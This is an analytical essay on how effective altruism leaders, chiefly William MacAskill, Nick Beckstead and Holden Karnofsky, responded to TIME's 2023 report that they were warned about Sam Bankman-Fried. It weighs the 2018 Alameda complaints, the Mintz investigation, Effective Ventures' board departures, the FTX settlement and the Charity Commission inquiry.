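# How effective altruism leaders responded to TIME's report that they were warned about Sam Bankman-Fried

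## What TIME reported in March 2023, and the first replies

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its most prominent donors, made a fortune in cryptocurrency and promised to give it away. FTX, the crypto exchange he started in 2019, collapsed in November 2022 after more than $8 billion of customers' money was misused. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

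After FTX collapsed, leaders of the effective altruism (EA) movement said that Sam Bankman-Fried had deceived them. On 15 March 2023, TIME published Charlotte Alter's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. It reported that several of those leaders had heard serious complaints about his honesty as early as 2018, a year before FTX existed, and had then taken tens of millions of dollars from his charitable fund for EA causes. None of the three leaders Alter named as having received the complaints answered her detailed questions.

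### The people and the organisations

The best known of the three is William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's main institutions. In 2013 he met Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT, and persuaded him that he could do more good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away. Effective altruists call this "earning to give". Bankman-Fried went to work at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. He also sat on the board of CEA's US arm until 2019, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022).

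Bankman-Fried co-founded the crypto trading firm Alameda Research in the autumn of 2017 as a way of earning to give on a much larger scale. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had been CEA's chief executive, and the two planned to donate half of the profits. Luke Ding, a former currency trader who gave to EA causes, invested $6 million. Another EA donor, Jaan Tallinn, lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. Sources told TIME that without such donors, the firm would have needed months to raise anything close to that, and on worse terms. Nearly all the early staff were also effective altruists, so a quarrel at Alameda divided members of the movement, and the people who lost it already knew the movement's leaders.

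Nick Beckstead, also a philosopher, later ran the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making fund that Bankman-Fried started in 2022. MacAskill advised it without pay. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes that had no formal relationship with Bankman-Fried or his companies.

Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of linked UK and US charities, used to be called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The CEA board on which Bankman-Fried sat in 2018 was therefore the board of a charity that later took the name EV. After the change, CEA was the name of one project inside EV, alongside the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and others. MacAskill wrote in 2023 in *William_MacAskill's Quick takes*, his page of short posts on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), that he had been on the UK charity's board for eleven years.

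### The 2018 Alameda split

The trouble at Alameda began within months of its launch, and much of it concerned bookkeeping. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there and the only former employee to criticise Bankman-Fried to TIME under her own name, said the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. Bankman-Fried still pushed for more and more trades and transfers. She said he did not separate the firm's trading capital from its operating funds. Another former colleague described trying to introduce basic corporate controls and repeatedly finding that Bankman-Fried had taken dangerous shortcuts, many of which he had hidden.

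There was also a dispute about who owned the company. Early executives believed Bankman-Fried had agreed to 40% control, but two people told Alter that he had registered himself as the sole owner. Three former employees said he had had inappropriate romantic relationships with subordinates.

In early April 2018, four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room at the firm's new offices in Berkeley, California. In a planning document they had prepared, which TIME obtained, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of knowingly breaking obligations, especially to creditors. They wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." They also wrote that he had dismissed calls for better accounting, inflated the expected value of adding new exchanges, misreported numbers and failed to tell investors about poor performance. They said that most employees thought him negligent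 and unethical, and that the team did not trust him to meet investors alone.

Mac Aulay and the other managers offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned as chief executive, and threatened to quit if he refused. According to two people in the room, he sat in silence, then left. The next day he returned and told them he would not step down. The four other members of the management team resigned, and roughly half of the 30 employees left too. Mac Aulay, an Australian whose work visa depended on Alameda, had to leave the United States soon afterwards. Bankman-Fried moved to Hong Kong, rebuilt the firm with a small group of allies, and started FTX in the spring of 2019 while still running Alameda.

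Mac Aulay has said little in public about why she left. In a tweet after the collapse, which Semafor quoted, she wrote that she and others had resigned "in part due to concerns over risk management and business ethics".

The planning document is the best evidence of what Bankman-Fried's colleagues thought of him in 2018, because they wrote it four years before FTX collapsed. It is also one side's case in a fight over control of a company, and Alter does not report that MacAskill, Beckstead or Karnofsky ever read it. Some of what her sources told her later should be treated with similar caution. Bouscal said that every other long-time effective altruist at the firm had left over the same concerns, but about half of the staff stayed, and by her own account almost all of the early staff came from the movement.

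### What people reportedly told the leaders

Alter based the article on interviews with seven people familiar with the matter and on documents from the time. Most of her sources asked for anonymity because they feared professional retaliation or did not want to be drawn into Bankman-Fried's legal case.

Her central claim is about MacAskill. At least three different people, she wrote, cautioned him about Bankman-Fried in a series of conversations in 2018 and 2019. Four people who knew of those conversations told her so, and she had also seen emails. TIME's sources said that MacAskill and Beckstead heard repeatedly that Bankman-Fried

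- was untrustworthy, and that colleagues had caught him lying during his first months at Alameda;
- refused to adopt standard business practices;
- had inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates.

The claim about Karnofsky is slightly different. Four people told Alter that Mac Aulay "and others" had warned all three men in the weeks before the April confrontation and in the months after it. Mac Aulay reportedly raised Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, his manoeuvring to own the whole company after promising otherwise, and his relationships with subordinates. The wording doesn't make clear which of the three she spoke to herself and which heard from someone else, and this mattered when Karnofsky replied.

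The emails are stronger evidence than the interviews because they do not depend on anyone's memory. TIME reported that by the end of 2018, senior figures in the movement were debating by email whether Bankman-Fried should remain on CEA's board. One person wrote that they had taken their worries about his trustworthiness directly to MacAskill, who had dismissed them as "rumor". This email is a written record from the time of both a warning and a response, though it gives only the correspondent's summary of MacAskill's answer, and Alter did not print the message in full. Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019, and CEA reportedly carried out an internal review concerning Alameda the same year.

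Parts of this were already public. In November 2022, Semafor reported, citing one person with knowledge of the discussions, that CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda in 2018 and took no action. That same month, a writer with friends at early Alameda commented on the Forum post *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that many of them had left all at once, unhappy with Bankman-Fried. He added that he was not accusing EA leaders of knowing about fraud. TIME added the names of the leaders and an account of what they had supposedly heard.

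The weakest part of the story is its account of how the leaders reacted, which Alter acknowledged was "not entirely clear". Her sources said that leaders played the complaints down, treated them as the usual squabbles of a start-up, or regarded them as one person's word against another's. Bouscal, a close friend of Mac Aulay, alleged that MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. Three people at EA organisations thought that the leaders could hardly have missed the mutiny or its causes. They inferred this from how small the movement was, and the inference is probably sound, but it cannot establish what any particular person knew.

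One senior member of the movement offered TIME a partial explanation, saying that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at CEA. They were therefore inclined to discount the person who may have complained most loudly. But the same source thought that MacAskill and Beckstead both had a good deal of evidence that Bankman-Fried was "not ethically good". An early employee who kept quiet said that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement, particularly his closeness to MacAskill, discouraged anyone who hoped to work at an EA organisation from speaking up. A person who did warn others recalled Bankman-Fried boasting that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over them.

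Alter also reported that none of her sources alleged criminal conduct by the movement's leaders. None of the people who complained in 2018 and 2019 said that they had warned of a specific crime, and none had foreseen a fraud on the scale of FTX. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, after the split. At their strongest, the warnings were that Bankman-Fried lied and did not keep proper accounts. They fell well short of a tip-off about stolen deposits, but they described much more than a personality clash and bore directly on whether to hold him up as an example to others, as MacAskill went on to do. In 2022, MacAskill called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam" on the 80,000 Hours podcast and vouched for Bankman-Fried in text messages to Elon Musk.

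### The money

The FTX Future Fund gave more than $160 million to EA causes in less than nine months of 2022. TIME counted about $33 million of that, roughly a fifth, going to organisations connected to MacAskill. Longview Philanthropy, where he sat on the advisory board, received $17.9 million. CEA received $13.9 million, and the Global Priorities Institute, whose advisory board he chaired, received $1.2 million. Alter did not suggest that MacAskill profited personally from these grants.

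She did suggest a motive, writing that the warnings may have forced a choice between accepting a rich donor with doubtful ethics and giving up millions for the cause. A person who had worked closely with MacAskill more bluntly described "greed for access to a bunch of money", with "a philosopher twist". When Mac Aulay and her colleagues complained in 2018, the Future Fund would not exist for another four years, and Alameda was a young firm that had just lost half of its staff. Large grants cannot explain why leaders discounted the complaints then, although the hope of future donations might. The motive makes more sense for 2022, when Beckstead and MacAskill joined the fund with whatever they remembered of the complaints.

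### The tweets of November 2022 and the replies to TIME

MacAskill first responded publicly to the collapse in a Twitter thread on 11 November 2022, which he reposted the next day on the EA Forum as *A personal statement on FTX* (MacAskill, 2022). He thought it more likely than not that senior people at FTX had used customer deposits to bail out Alameda. If so, he wrote, he was outraged, and he did not know whether his rage at Bankman-Fried, whom he had trusted, was stronger than his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". He added that some of FTX's goodwill had come from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and that he would be ashamed if that goodwill had helped to launder a fraud.

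Alter described the leaders' statements after the collapse as professions of "outrage and ignorance". The outrage is plain. MacAskill professed ignorance of the misuse of customers' money, and nothing in her report contradicts him. But his thread did not mention the 2018 split at Alameda, the complaints or the discussion of CEA's board, and a reader who knew only the thread would have supposed that no one had ever challenged his trust in Bankman-Fried. On the day of the repost, a Forum user, Milan Griffes, asked what checks MacAskill had made before he agreed to advise the Future Fund, and whether he had known about the 2018 dispute.

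He did not answer. Later that winter MacAskill wrote that he would say no more for now because he was still working out what had happened. He pointed to the reasoning in *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot*, where Karnofsky (2022) said he wanted a public discussion of the warning signs but did not want to rush it.

By March the reason for not commenting had changed. MacAskill told TIME that he did not want to "front-run or undermine" an independent investigation, which EV had commissioned in December 2022, by giving his own recollections in public. He hoped to respond more fully once it was over. Beckstead cited the same investigation, and so did EV's spokesperson, who declined to comment while it was under way. Karnofsky did not respond to a list of questions. CEA did not reply to repeated requests to explain why Bankman-Fried had left its board, and Bankman-Fried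 declined, through a lawyer, to comment. The article was therefore published without any of the people it was about confirming, denying or correcting it.

### Reactions on the EA Forum

MacAskill posted a short note on the Forum soon after the article appeared. He wrote that he had "major issues with the piece" but did not plan to respond to it yet. He would not comment publicly on FTX until the investigation ended, which he thought would take at least two more months, and he apologised for how frustrating this would be. He did not name any of the issues, so readers could not tell which claims he disputed.

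A few months later, with the investigation still running, MacAskill went slightly further. He wrote that he had had "no idea" that Bankman-Fried and others were misusing customer funds, and that even in hindsight he did not think he had had reason to suspect it. He wished he had been far less trusting. Alter had not accused him of knowing about or having reason to suspect the misuse. Her sources said he had heard that Bankman-Fried was a liar, and he still did not address that claim.

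Of the three leaders, only Karnofsky addressed a specific claim. He wrote that he did not remember Mac Aulay contacting him about Bankman-Fried and had found no sign of it in his email, but he was not confident that it hadn't happened. He did confirm that in 2018 he had heard accusations that Bankman-Fried communicated in ways that left people confused or misled, often with some doubt about whether this was intentional. Karnofsky made some effort to understand the complaints, felt "vaguely nervous", and spoke to a few people in private, but never concluded that a public step was clearly warranted. He added that nothing he heard came anywhere near what later emerged about FTX.

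Karnofsky also explained why he had held back once Bankman-Fried became famous. He wrote that without very strong evidence of misconduct, an attack by one of the field's two major funders on the other would have looked like a turf war. In a longer reflection, collected in the Forum post *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX*, he regretted having treated the matter as outside his responsibility. He wished he had reasoned that a man so closely associated with effective altruism needed looking into, whoever was to blame for the association.

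Karnofsky's account supports TIME's main point that complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty reached at least one of the movement's most senior figures in 2018. It describes the complaints in milder terms than TIME did, and it does not confirm Mac Aulay's own part.

Other Forum users disagreed about whether the remaining silence was reasonable. One told MacAskill that waiting was "perfectly sensible" and that he would do the same. But a reader of *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX* argued that the investigation did not necessarily create a legal obstacle to MacAskill or Beckstead speaking immediately. That reader had been stepping back from the movement for months, partly because so few of its leaders would publicly discuss what should change.

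## The Mintz investigation and the board departures

The investigation that MacAskill, Beckstead and EV cited to TIME began about three months before Alter's article appeared. EV hired the law firm Mintz to conduct it soon after FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Mintz finished in September 2023, and EV announced the result on 13 December, the month after Bankman-Fried's conviction.

### What EV wanted to know

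Zach Robinson became chief executive of EV's US charity in January 2023, while the investigation was under way. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), he wrote that the people behind it had wanted it for different reasons, mostly because EV knew so little about what had happened at FTX. The FTX bankruptcy estate might take legal action, and EV needed the facts before it could respond. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, looks more favourably on charities that investigate their own problems. EV also wanted to find out whether anyone there had been involved in wrongdoing at FTX, or had done anything else that should affect whether they kept an influential position.

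Only that last purpose is close to what TIME reported. A trustee who dismissed good evidence that a donor was dishonest would not have committed a crime, but EV might still have wanted him off the board. EV has not published any conclusion Mintz may have reached about such conduct.

Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the New York office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. According to Robinson, legal fees for the investigation and related work came to more than $750,000, not including EV staff time.

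### The published finding

EV made one result public, which was that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including employees, project leaders and trustees, knew of the criminal fraud the jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of. The next day Halperin confirmed on the EA Forum that EV had reported this accurately, and added that the trial had since reinforced the finding. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who had pleaded guilty and were cooperating with prosecutors, testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew about the fraud.

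There is little reason to doubt the finding, because the witnesses had no obvious motive to protect anyone at EV. Jason, a Forum user, pointed out in a comment on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that former insiders could expect lighter sentences the more people they helped to convict.

But TIME's report concerned earlier warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty and conduct. Mintz's finding would be true whether MacAskill had heard all of those warnings or none. The finding also does not cover Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy.

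Robinson acknowledged in the December announcement that "knowledge of criminal activity isn't the only concern" and promised to share other lessons later. He did so in October 2024, writing that EV had made mistakes that harmed the community, and that many kinds of mistake fall short of complicity in a crime. He focused on how EV was run and did not discuss who had been told what about Bankman-Fried in 2018.

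EV gave two reasons for keeping the rest of Mintz's work private. Publication could expose what people had told the investigators in confidence, and it could waive legal privilege, the right to keep communications with one's lawyers confidential. Both reasons are ordinary and would have applied whether the unpublished findings were embarrassing or harmless. Jason argued that an organisation that fears lawsuits has every reason to publish facts that would discourage them, so readers may infer something when it does not deny a damaging claim. The inference is fair but weak, because lawyers often advise silence even when the facts are favourable. Still, EV published one conclusion without releasing the evidence behind it, and it has not explained why it could not have done the same on whether its trustees were warned.

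### Why EV and MacAskill said so little

In November and December 2022, before Mintz had got far with its work, EV required staff and board members to get central approval for any public statement about FTX. EV relaxed the rule slightly in late December and much more in February 2023. From then on, staff and board members needed approval only to discuss EV's relationship with FTX or EV's legal structure, and they could use some pre-approved wording. By October 2024, the restrictions covered the details and legal implications of EV's settlement with FTX, and EV's legal structure.

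EV's relationship with FTX was therefore still a restricted subject when TIME published its report. The policy covered MacAskill and Beckstead as trustees but not Karnofsky, which may partly explain why only he addressed a specific claim.

Robinson, who was not the policy's main designer, wrote that EV's lawyers had repeatedly and strongly warned against public statements. EV housed about a dozen projects in the same two charities, so if one person's remarks provoked a lawsuit, all of the projects would bear the cost, including those with no interest in discussing FTX. Americans are readier to sue than the British, but British legal privilege protects fewer communications, and EV feared that it might face the American risk of lawsuits with only British protection. Some questions also took a long time to answer. EV could not immediately work out even how much of FTX's money it held.

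Robinson conceded that EV's managers had been fairly confident at the time that the policy was too strict. When they pressed their outside lawyers, the advice often turned out to be broader than necessary, but the few people who could have rewritten the rules were busy with other emergencies. He also acknowledged that EV had failed to explain the policy properly to the public, and that some of its staff stayed quiet even after it had loosened because they were frightened or confused. He thought the policy had "seriously worsened community sense-making" and damaged trust in the movement's leaders, but he was "very unsure" whether adopting it had been a mistake, since it might have saved people from undeserved lawsuits.

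MacAskill drafted a blog post and replies to Forum comments soon after the collapse, but his own lawyers strongly advised him against speaking. Their reasons were general, as they had seen many people talk publicly about ongoing cases and regret it. They told him things would be clearer by January, but that date kept moving back.

By March 2023, MacAskill wrote, he felt comfortable speaking and had a post ready, but this time Mintz objected. He recalled the firm telling him something to the effect that it would be on the verge of resigning from the investigation if he published the draft. Mintz feared that his statements might taint other witnesses or affect what they told its lawyers. EV generally wanted to follow Mintz's view but could not share its legal advice with him, so he found it hard to weigh the downsides for himself.

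Robinson's account supports MacAskill. Robinson wrote that MacAskill had tried many times to post something, and that EV's lawyers had strongly advised the charity not to let him, partly because of the investigation. The worry about witnesses was reasonable because MacAskill was the most influential person in the movement, and people whose careers depended on it might well have adjusted their recollections to match his.

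That worry can explain the silence only until Mintz finished, which EV dated to September 2023. According to MacAskill, the report was "fully finished" and the settlement complete in December. He then travelled for two months, and a podcast host's schedule delayed his first interviews until March 2024. They came out in April, 13 months after Alter's article. He did not say what was in the March 2023 draft, so it is unclear whether it would have dealt with the 2018 complaints.

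Several people argued about the delay in the comments on his post. Nathan Young suggested that a movement willing to spend millions on building a community might reasonably have risked a fifth as much on lawsuits to spare that community so much frustration. Michael_PJ replied that people should need a very strong reason to ignore legal advice, and that only hindsight made it obvious how much frustration there would be.

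Jason thought that whether silence was the right advice depended on the client. He had very little doubt that it was right for anyone who had worked for the Future Fund or formally advised it. But he thought EV's lawyers would focus on EV's legal risks and give too little weight to whether the wider community could learn what had happened, and that a charity need not always put its own legal interest first. He also noted that one person's statements might harm others who had never agreed to the risk. His distinction between clients seems the fairest approach. It largely excuses MacAskill's silence in the first months, but leaves EV responsible for a decision that its own chief executive could not confidently defend.

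Another commenter, Denis, who had spent 20 years at a multinational company, defended the silence for a different reason. He thought any admission that the movement should have done better would only tie it more closely to Bankman-Fried's crimes in the public mind. Jason answered that a company following the usual rules of crisis management would also have dropped MacAskill and Beckstead immediately, whether or not they were to blame. EV kept both on its boards for most of 2023.

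### The two resignations

Beckstead left the boards of both EV charities on 23 August 2023. MacAskill left the UK board on 21 September.

Both left the board mainly because they were recused from decisions in which they had a conflict of interest. Both had worked with the Future Fund, and Beckstead had also run the FTX Foundation, the charity behind it. From November 2022, neither took part in board business about the collapse. The recusals soon extended to many other decisions, because trustees could not sensibly discuss them without considering how the collapse had affected EV.

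In *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*, EV explained that it had gradually become clear that Beckstead could not contribute enough to justify staying. Beckstead said that this might not change for some time, at a point when EV especially needed active trustees. MacAskill had announced earlier in the year that he intended to leave, and had planned to stay until EV found replacements, but recruitment took longer than expected. According to *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*, he felt that it no longer made sense to wait when he still could not take part in so much of the board's business.

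EV did not attribute either departure to TIME's article or to anything Mintz had found. MacAskill resigned in the same month Mintz finished, but he had announced his plan while the investigation was still under way, so the timing is poor evidence that one led to the other. All the other trustees who served at the time of the collapse eventually left too, for reasons ranging from burnout to open disagreement. Rebecca Kagan resigned from the US board in April 2023 because she disagreed with its approach.

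Some Forum users wanted to know why Beckstead and MacAskill had stayed so long. One asked Beckstead what had changed since his recusals began in November 2022, and why EV had not made finding new trustees one of its first tasks after the collapse. Robinson's later description of the job partly explains the delay. Trustees faced long hours and public criticism, and before the settlement, candidates could not see the privileged material that would have shown them what they were taking on. EV's explanation accounts well for why the two men left, but is less convincing on why a charity in crisis kept trustees who could not discuss that crisis for nine months.

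### The settlement and the Charity Commission

EV announced a settlement with the FTX bankruptcy estate on the same day as Mintz's finding. Its two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The UK charity's share was about $4.2 million. EV also said it would turn its projects, including CEA and 80,000 Hours, into independent organisations so that one project's legal troubles would no longer endanger the others.

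EV had meanwhile begun checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson wrote that it also now gives more weight to judgements of character, even where there is no evidence of a crime. Complaints like those of 2018 would presumably count under this policy. Robinson doubted that the new checks would have uncovered the fraud itself, which he thought would have taken at least an expert financial audit.

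EV UK reported FTX's collapse to its regulator, the Charity Commission, on 19 November 2022, and the Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later, also well before TIME's article. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), published on 22 May, covered the risk to the charity's assets and how its trustees governed it, including their relationships with funders and handling of conflicts of interest. It also dealt with a safeguarding matter unrelated to FTX.

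The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse, setting aside the FTX money and keeping the two conflicted trustees out of the relevant decisions. It was more critical of how the charity had been run before then. Beckstead and MacAskill held roles at both the charity and the FTX Foundation, and it had not always been clear which one they were acting for. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts when they joined. EV UK had financial policies but did not follow or review them regularly as its income grew. The Commission nevertheless found no evidence that any conflict over the foundation's money had gone unmanaged, and in its press release it reported no evidence of improper conduct by the trustees (Charity Commission, 2024).

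Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed this as a finding of no wrongdoing. Its UK chief executive, Gledhill, did the same more cautiously in his Forum post, *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* (2024). In the comments, a user called Ramiro took a "slightly less rosy" view, arguing that a movement that criticises other charities as ineffective had let one of its central organisations go without basic controls. Gledhill agreed that the full report gave a more rounded picture than his summary.

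The Commission's report does not mention Alameda, the 2018 complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty or the discussion of his place on the board. This may be partly because he sat on the board of the US charity, and the Commission regulates only charities in England and Wales. It cleared the trustees of improper conduct in running the UK charity and looking after FTX's money, but made no finding on what MacAskill or Beckstead did about complaints they had reportedly heard four years before the collapse.

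## MacAskill's 2024 account of what he had been told

MacAskill gave his side in April 2024. He first discussed FTX at length with the podcaster Sam Harris in Making Sense's *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, released on 1 April, though they mostly talked about why Bankman-Fried had done what he did. On 16 April, in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, the host, Spencer Greenberg, asked MacAskill about the Alameda split and the threat MacAskill had allegedly made. Two days later, MacAskill published written answers on the EA Forum that included details he had not given Greenberg.

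MacAskill confirmed the core of TIME's report. He said that a number of people had been "very unhappy with Sam" in 2018 and that he had spoken to them about it. His account differs from TIME's mainly on what they told him.

### When he heard, and from whom

MacAskill wrote that he had no part in the dispute at Alameda and "heard about it only afterwards". TIME reported that Mac Aulay and others gave warnings both in the weeks before the April 2018 confrontation and in the months after it. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Alter did not say which of the three leaders received which warnings, and the early ones may have gone to Beckstead or Karnofsky. MacAskill was also describing only when he heard about the dispute. Someone could have complained to him about Bankman-Fried before there was an open dispute, and he did not say whether anyone had.

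MacAskill's dates are not wholly reliable. He told Clearer Thinking that the dispute took place in 2017, then wrote "early 2018" in his post, which matches TIME's report. The slip is trivial, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on his memory, six years later, of what happened in which week.

MacAskill said he had been more in touch with the people who left than with Bankman-Fried, and had no view about who was more in the right. The source he trusted most was the investor closest to the dispute, whom he did not name. TIME had reported warnings from at least three people, but MacAskill gave no number.

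### What the complaints were about

The people MacAskill spoke to described Bankman-Fried as "reckless, uninterested in management, bad at managing conflict", and as someone who would double down rather than accept a lower return. Alameda had started to lose money, and MacAskill came away believing it was a folly that would soon fail. He wrote that, with hindsight, the complaints were "absolutely a foreshadowing" of what happened at FTX.

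Nothing on this list concerns honesty, which was central to the warnings TIME described, but MacAskill did not deny hearing about dishonesty. A Forum user, AnonymousEAForumAccount, noticed this and asked him whether anyone had raised unethical behaviour and, if so, whether this was a significant share of the complaints. A week later another user, Elizabeth, asked whether he planned to answer any questions. No reply from MacAskill appears under either comment.

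His post also does not mention the "rumor" email that TIME saw, which concerned Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness and is hard to reconcile with a list of complaints about management. Karnofsky, too, remembered hearing in 2018 that Bankman-Fried left people misled, and it would be odd if this had reached Karnofsky but not MacAskill, who knew several of the people who had left. A commenter on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* believed that complaints about Alameda's ownership, and about Bankman-Fried's ethics in handling the split, had circulated widely among the movement's leaders, though this is hearsay and adds only a little. It seems more likely than not that MacAskill heard something about dishonesty in 2018, but it is not known how much he heard or how specific it was.

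MacAskill called the split a "management dispute". Elizabeth objected to the phrase because she thought the quarrel was about ethics, specifically Bankman-Fried's refusal to tell investors that Alameda had misplaced $4 million. Her source was Matt Levine's column on *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried. Ben West, who had taken part in the attempt to buy Bankman-Fried out, checked the agenda for the meeting and found nothing about concealing the lost money. West complained instead that Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their one-to-one meetings. As West recalled, Alameda made less money than it would have by buying and holding bitcoin. Even so, he was not sure he would call the dispute "benign".

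West's check rules out one story about the split, because the managers are unlikely to have left their central complaint off the agenda. It gives less support to MacAskill's phrase, "management dispute", because West did not say what else was on the agenda, and the planning document that TIME obtained accused Bankman-Fried of dishonesty, including towards investors. Jason, another commenter, thought that lying to investors was "pretty much diagnostic of fraud". MacAskill's phrase fits West's own grievances well enough, but it is too mild for the accusations in that document.

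### Relationships with subordinates

MacAskill's account directly contradicts that of TIME's sources, who said that people repeatedly told him and Beckstead about Bankman-Fried's inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates. When Greenberg raised the subject on Clearer Thinking, MacAskill said he had not known or heard about this in connection with the split. He said he had heard only that Bankman-Fried had dated one person at early Alameda, "not even really an employee, but someone at the same organization", and nothing to suggest that it was bad.

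In the podcast's official transcript, MacAskill adds that he had "heard about the scandal midway through 2022", months before FTX collapsed, but he doesn't explain which scandal he means. He may have meant only the one relationship, which he discusses in the next sentence. The line may also be mistranscribed, since the transcript elsewhere turns Jeff Kaufman, whose writing on venture capital MacAskill recommended, into "Jeff Hoffman". The line is too uncertain to show that MacAskill knew more than he said.

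Both sides may be describing the same conversation, in which one person meant to warn MacAskill about a boss's conduct and he took it as news that two colleagues had dated. But TIME's sources said he had heard this more than once, and he has not explained why they would think so.

### The alleged threat

Bouscal's claim that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay was based on a phone call in late 2018. She told TIME that she was waiting with Mac Aulay at Stockholm airport during the call, and that they talked immediately afterwards. She recalled MacAskill as hostile and on Bankman-Fried's side, but did not report any of his words.

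MacAskill said on Clearer Thinking that he had been distressed to read this and had no memory of threatening anyone. He pointed out that the allegation had not come from the person he had supposedly threatened, and said he had contacted that person. They agreed that they had had a "heated, tense" conversation, he said, but the other person did not think he had meant to intimidate them. He also remembered the conversation as being about "a different issue" from the Alameda split.

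Both sides agree that there was an angry call. Mac Aulay's view of it is known only second-hand, from a close friend and from MacAskill, the man accused. MacAskill's report also falls short of a denial, since a person can feel threatened by someone who did not intend it. David Mathers, a Forum commenter, found it easy to believe that there had been an argument without a threat, because the line between losing trust in someone and threatening them is blurry when you are powerful and might one day employ them. He found it much harder to believe that the call had nothing to do with Bankman-Fried, because he could not see what anyone would gain by lying to TIME about that. Jonas V, another commenter, thought a threat in any strong sense was unlikely, but said he had not tried to establish what happened.

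MacAskill did not say what the other issue was. Mac Aulay had recently run CEA, so the two could well have had other things to quarrel about. Without her account, there is no good way to tell whether MacAskill or Bouscal remembers the subject correctly.

### How Bankman-Fried left CEA's board

MacAskill explained in a footnote how Bankman-Fried came to leave CEA's board. Soon after the split, MacAskill asked the investor he trusted whether Bankman-Fried should be removed, and the investor said there was no need. A CEA employee with no connection to Alameda later suggested that Bankman-Fried leave because he did not make the board more diverse, he brought no particular skills or experience, and CEA now employed people from Alameda who were unhappy with him. Over the following year Bankman-Fried became busier. In mid-2019 CEA began to reform the board, and he agreed to step down.

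This fits Semafor's report that the trustees took no action in 2018, but the footnote does not mention the allegations they had reportedly considered or CEA's reported internal review of 2019. One person the investigators contacted told TIME that MacAskill had conducted part of the review himself. If so, he had looked into the matter more closely than his post suggests, and his findings, which neither he nor CEA has published, would be among the best evidence of what he knew.

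The footnote also makes MacAskill's description of the complaints a little harder to accept. If people had told him only that Bankman-Fried managed a trading firm poorly, it is not obvious why he would have asked whether to remove Bankman-Fried from a charity's board. The hostility between Bankman-Fried and CEA's former chief executive might be enough to explain the question, but doubts about Bankman-Fried's character would explain it better. The person MacAskill consulted still had money in Alameda, which made him well informed but hardly impartial.

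### Why he trusted Bankman-Fried by 2021

MacAskill wrote that by late 2021 he had learned from the split that Bankman-Fried "might be difficult to work with". He gave several reasons why this had not put him off advising the foundation. The main investor had kept some money in Alameda, so MacAskill concluded that the quarrel had been about whether the firm was well run and would make a profit, rather than whether Bankman-Fried was someone to avoid. The people who left had also predicted that Alameda would fail, but it and FTX grew enormously, and leading investment firms such as Sequoia invested. He thought that either the critics had been wrong or Bankman-Fried had matured.

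Many of the critics seemed to agree. During 2022, people from Alameda with old grievances advised the Future Fund, helped to distribute its money, accepted its grants or traded on FTX, and some kept a large part of their wealth there. When people with job offers from the FTX Foundation asked the early leavers for advice, none of them, as far as MacAskill knew, advised against accepting. Shortly after the collapse, one of the most central leavers, who had "probably the most animosity towards Sam" and had also started trading on FTX, wrote to MacAskill that they were as surprised as anyone.

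MacAskill also quoted a comment that a former Alameda employee wrote in a private document in March 2023. The employee had found Bankman-Fried "kind of miserable to work under", but not obviously worse than other successful businesspeople. The employee had predicted that Alameda would blow up and that FTX was a bad idea, but had then "conceded epistemic defeat" and felt in no position to say anything harsher.

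MacAskill then said that he had shown an earlier, similar draft of this passage to several people who left Alameda in 2018 or reduced their investment, and that they thought it was accurate. Most of the leaders' statements have had less support than this. The reviewers knew what the dispute had been about and what they themselves had believed in 2022, but they could not know what other people had told MacAskill in private. He did not name the reviewers or say whether Mac Aulay was among them.

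FTX's success showed that the critics had been wrong about Bankman-Fried's business, but not that they had been wrong about whether he lied to them in 2018, since a dishonest man can run a profitable company for years. The $40 billion was a fairly good reason to discount the complaints if they were only the ones MacAskill remembers, but hardly a reason if they were the ones TIME described. His defence of his judgement in 2021 therefore depends on what the complaints were, which is where his account is thinnest.

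A commenter called huw made a different objection, that the critics' later behaviour was "completely meaningless" as evidence because staying close to FTX and the Future Fund meant staying close to money, while keeping away hurt people's careers. This is convincing for critics who accepted a grant or congratulated Beckstead on his new job, but much less so for those who kept their savings on the exchange, since nobody does that to please a donor. Their deposits show that they believed FTX was solvent, but not that they had come to think its founder was honest.

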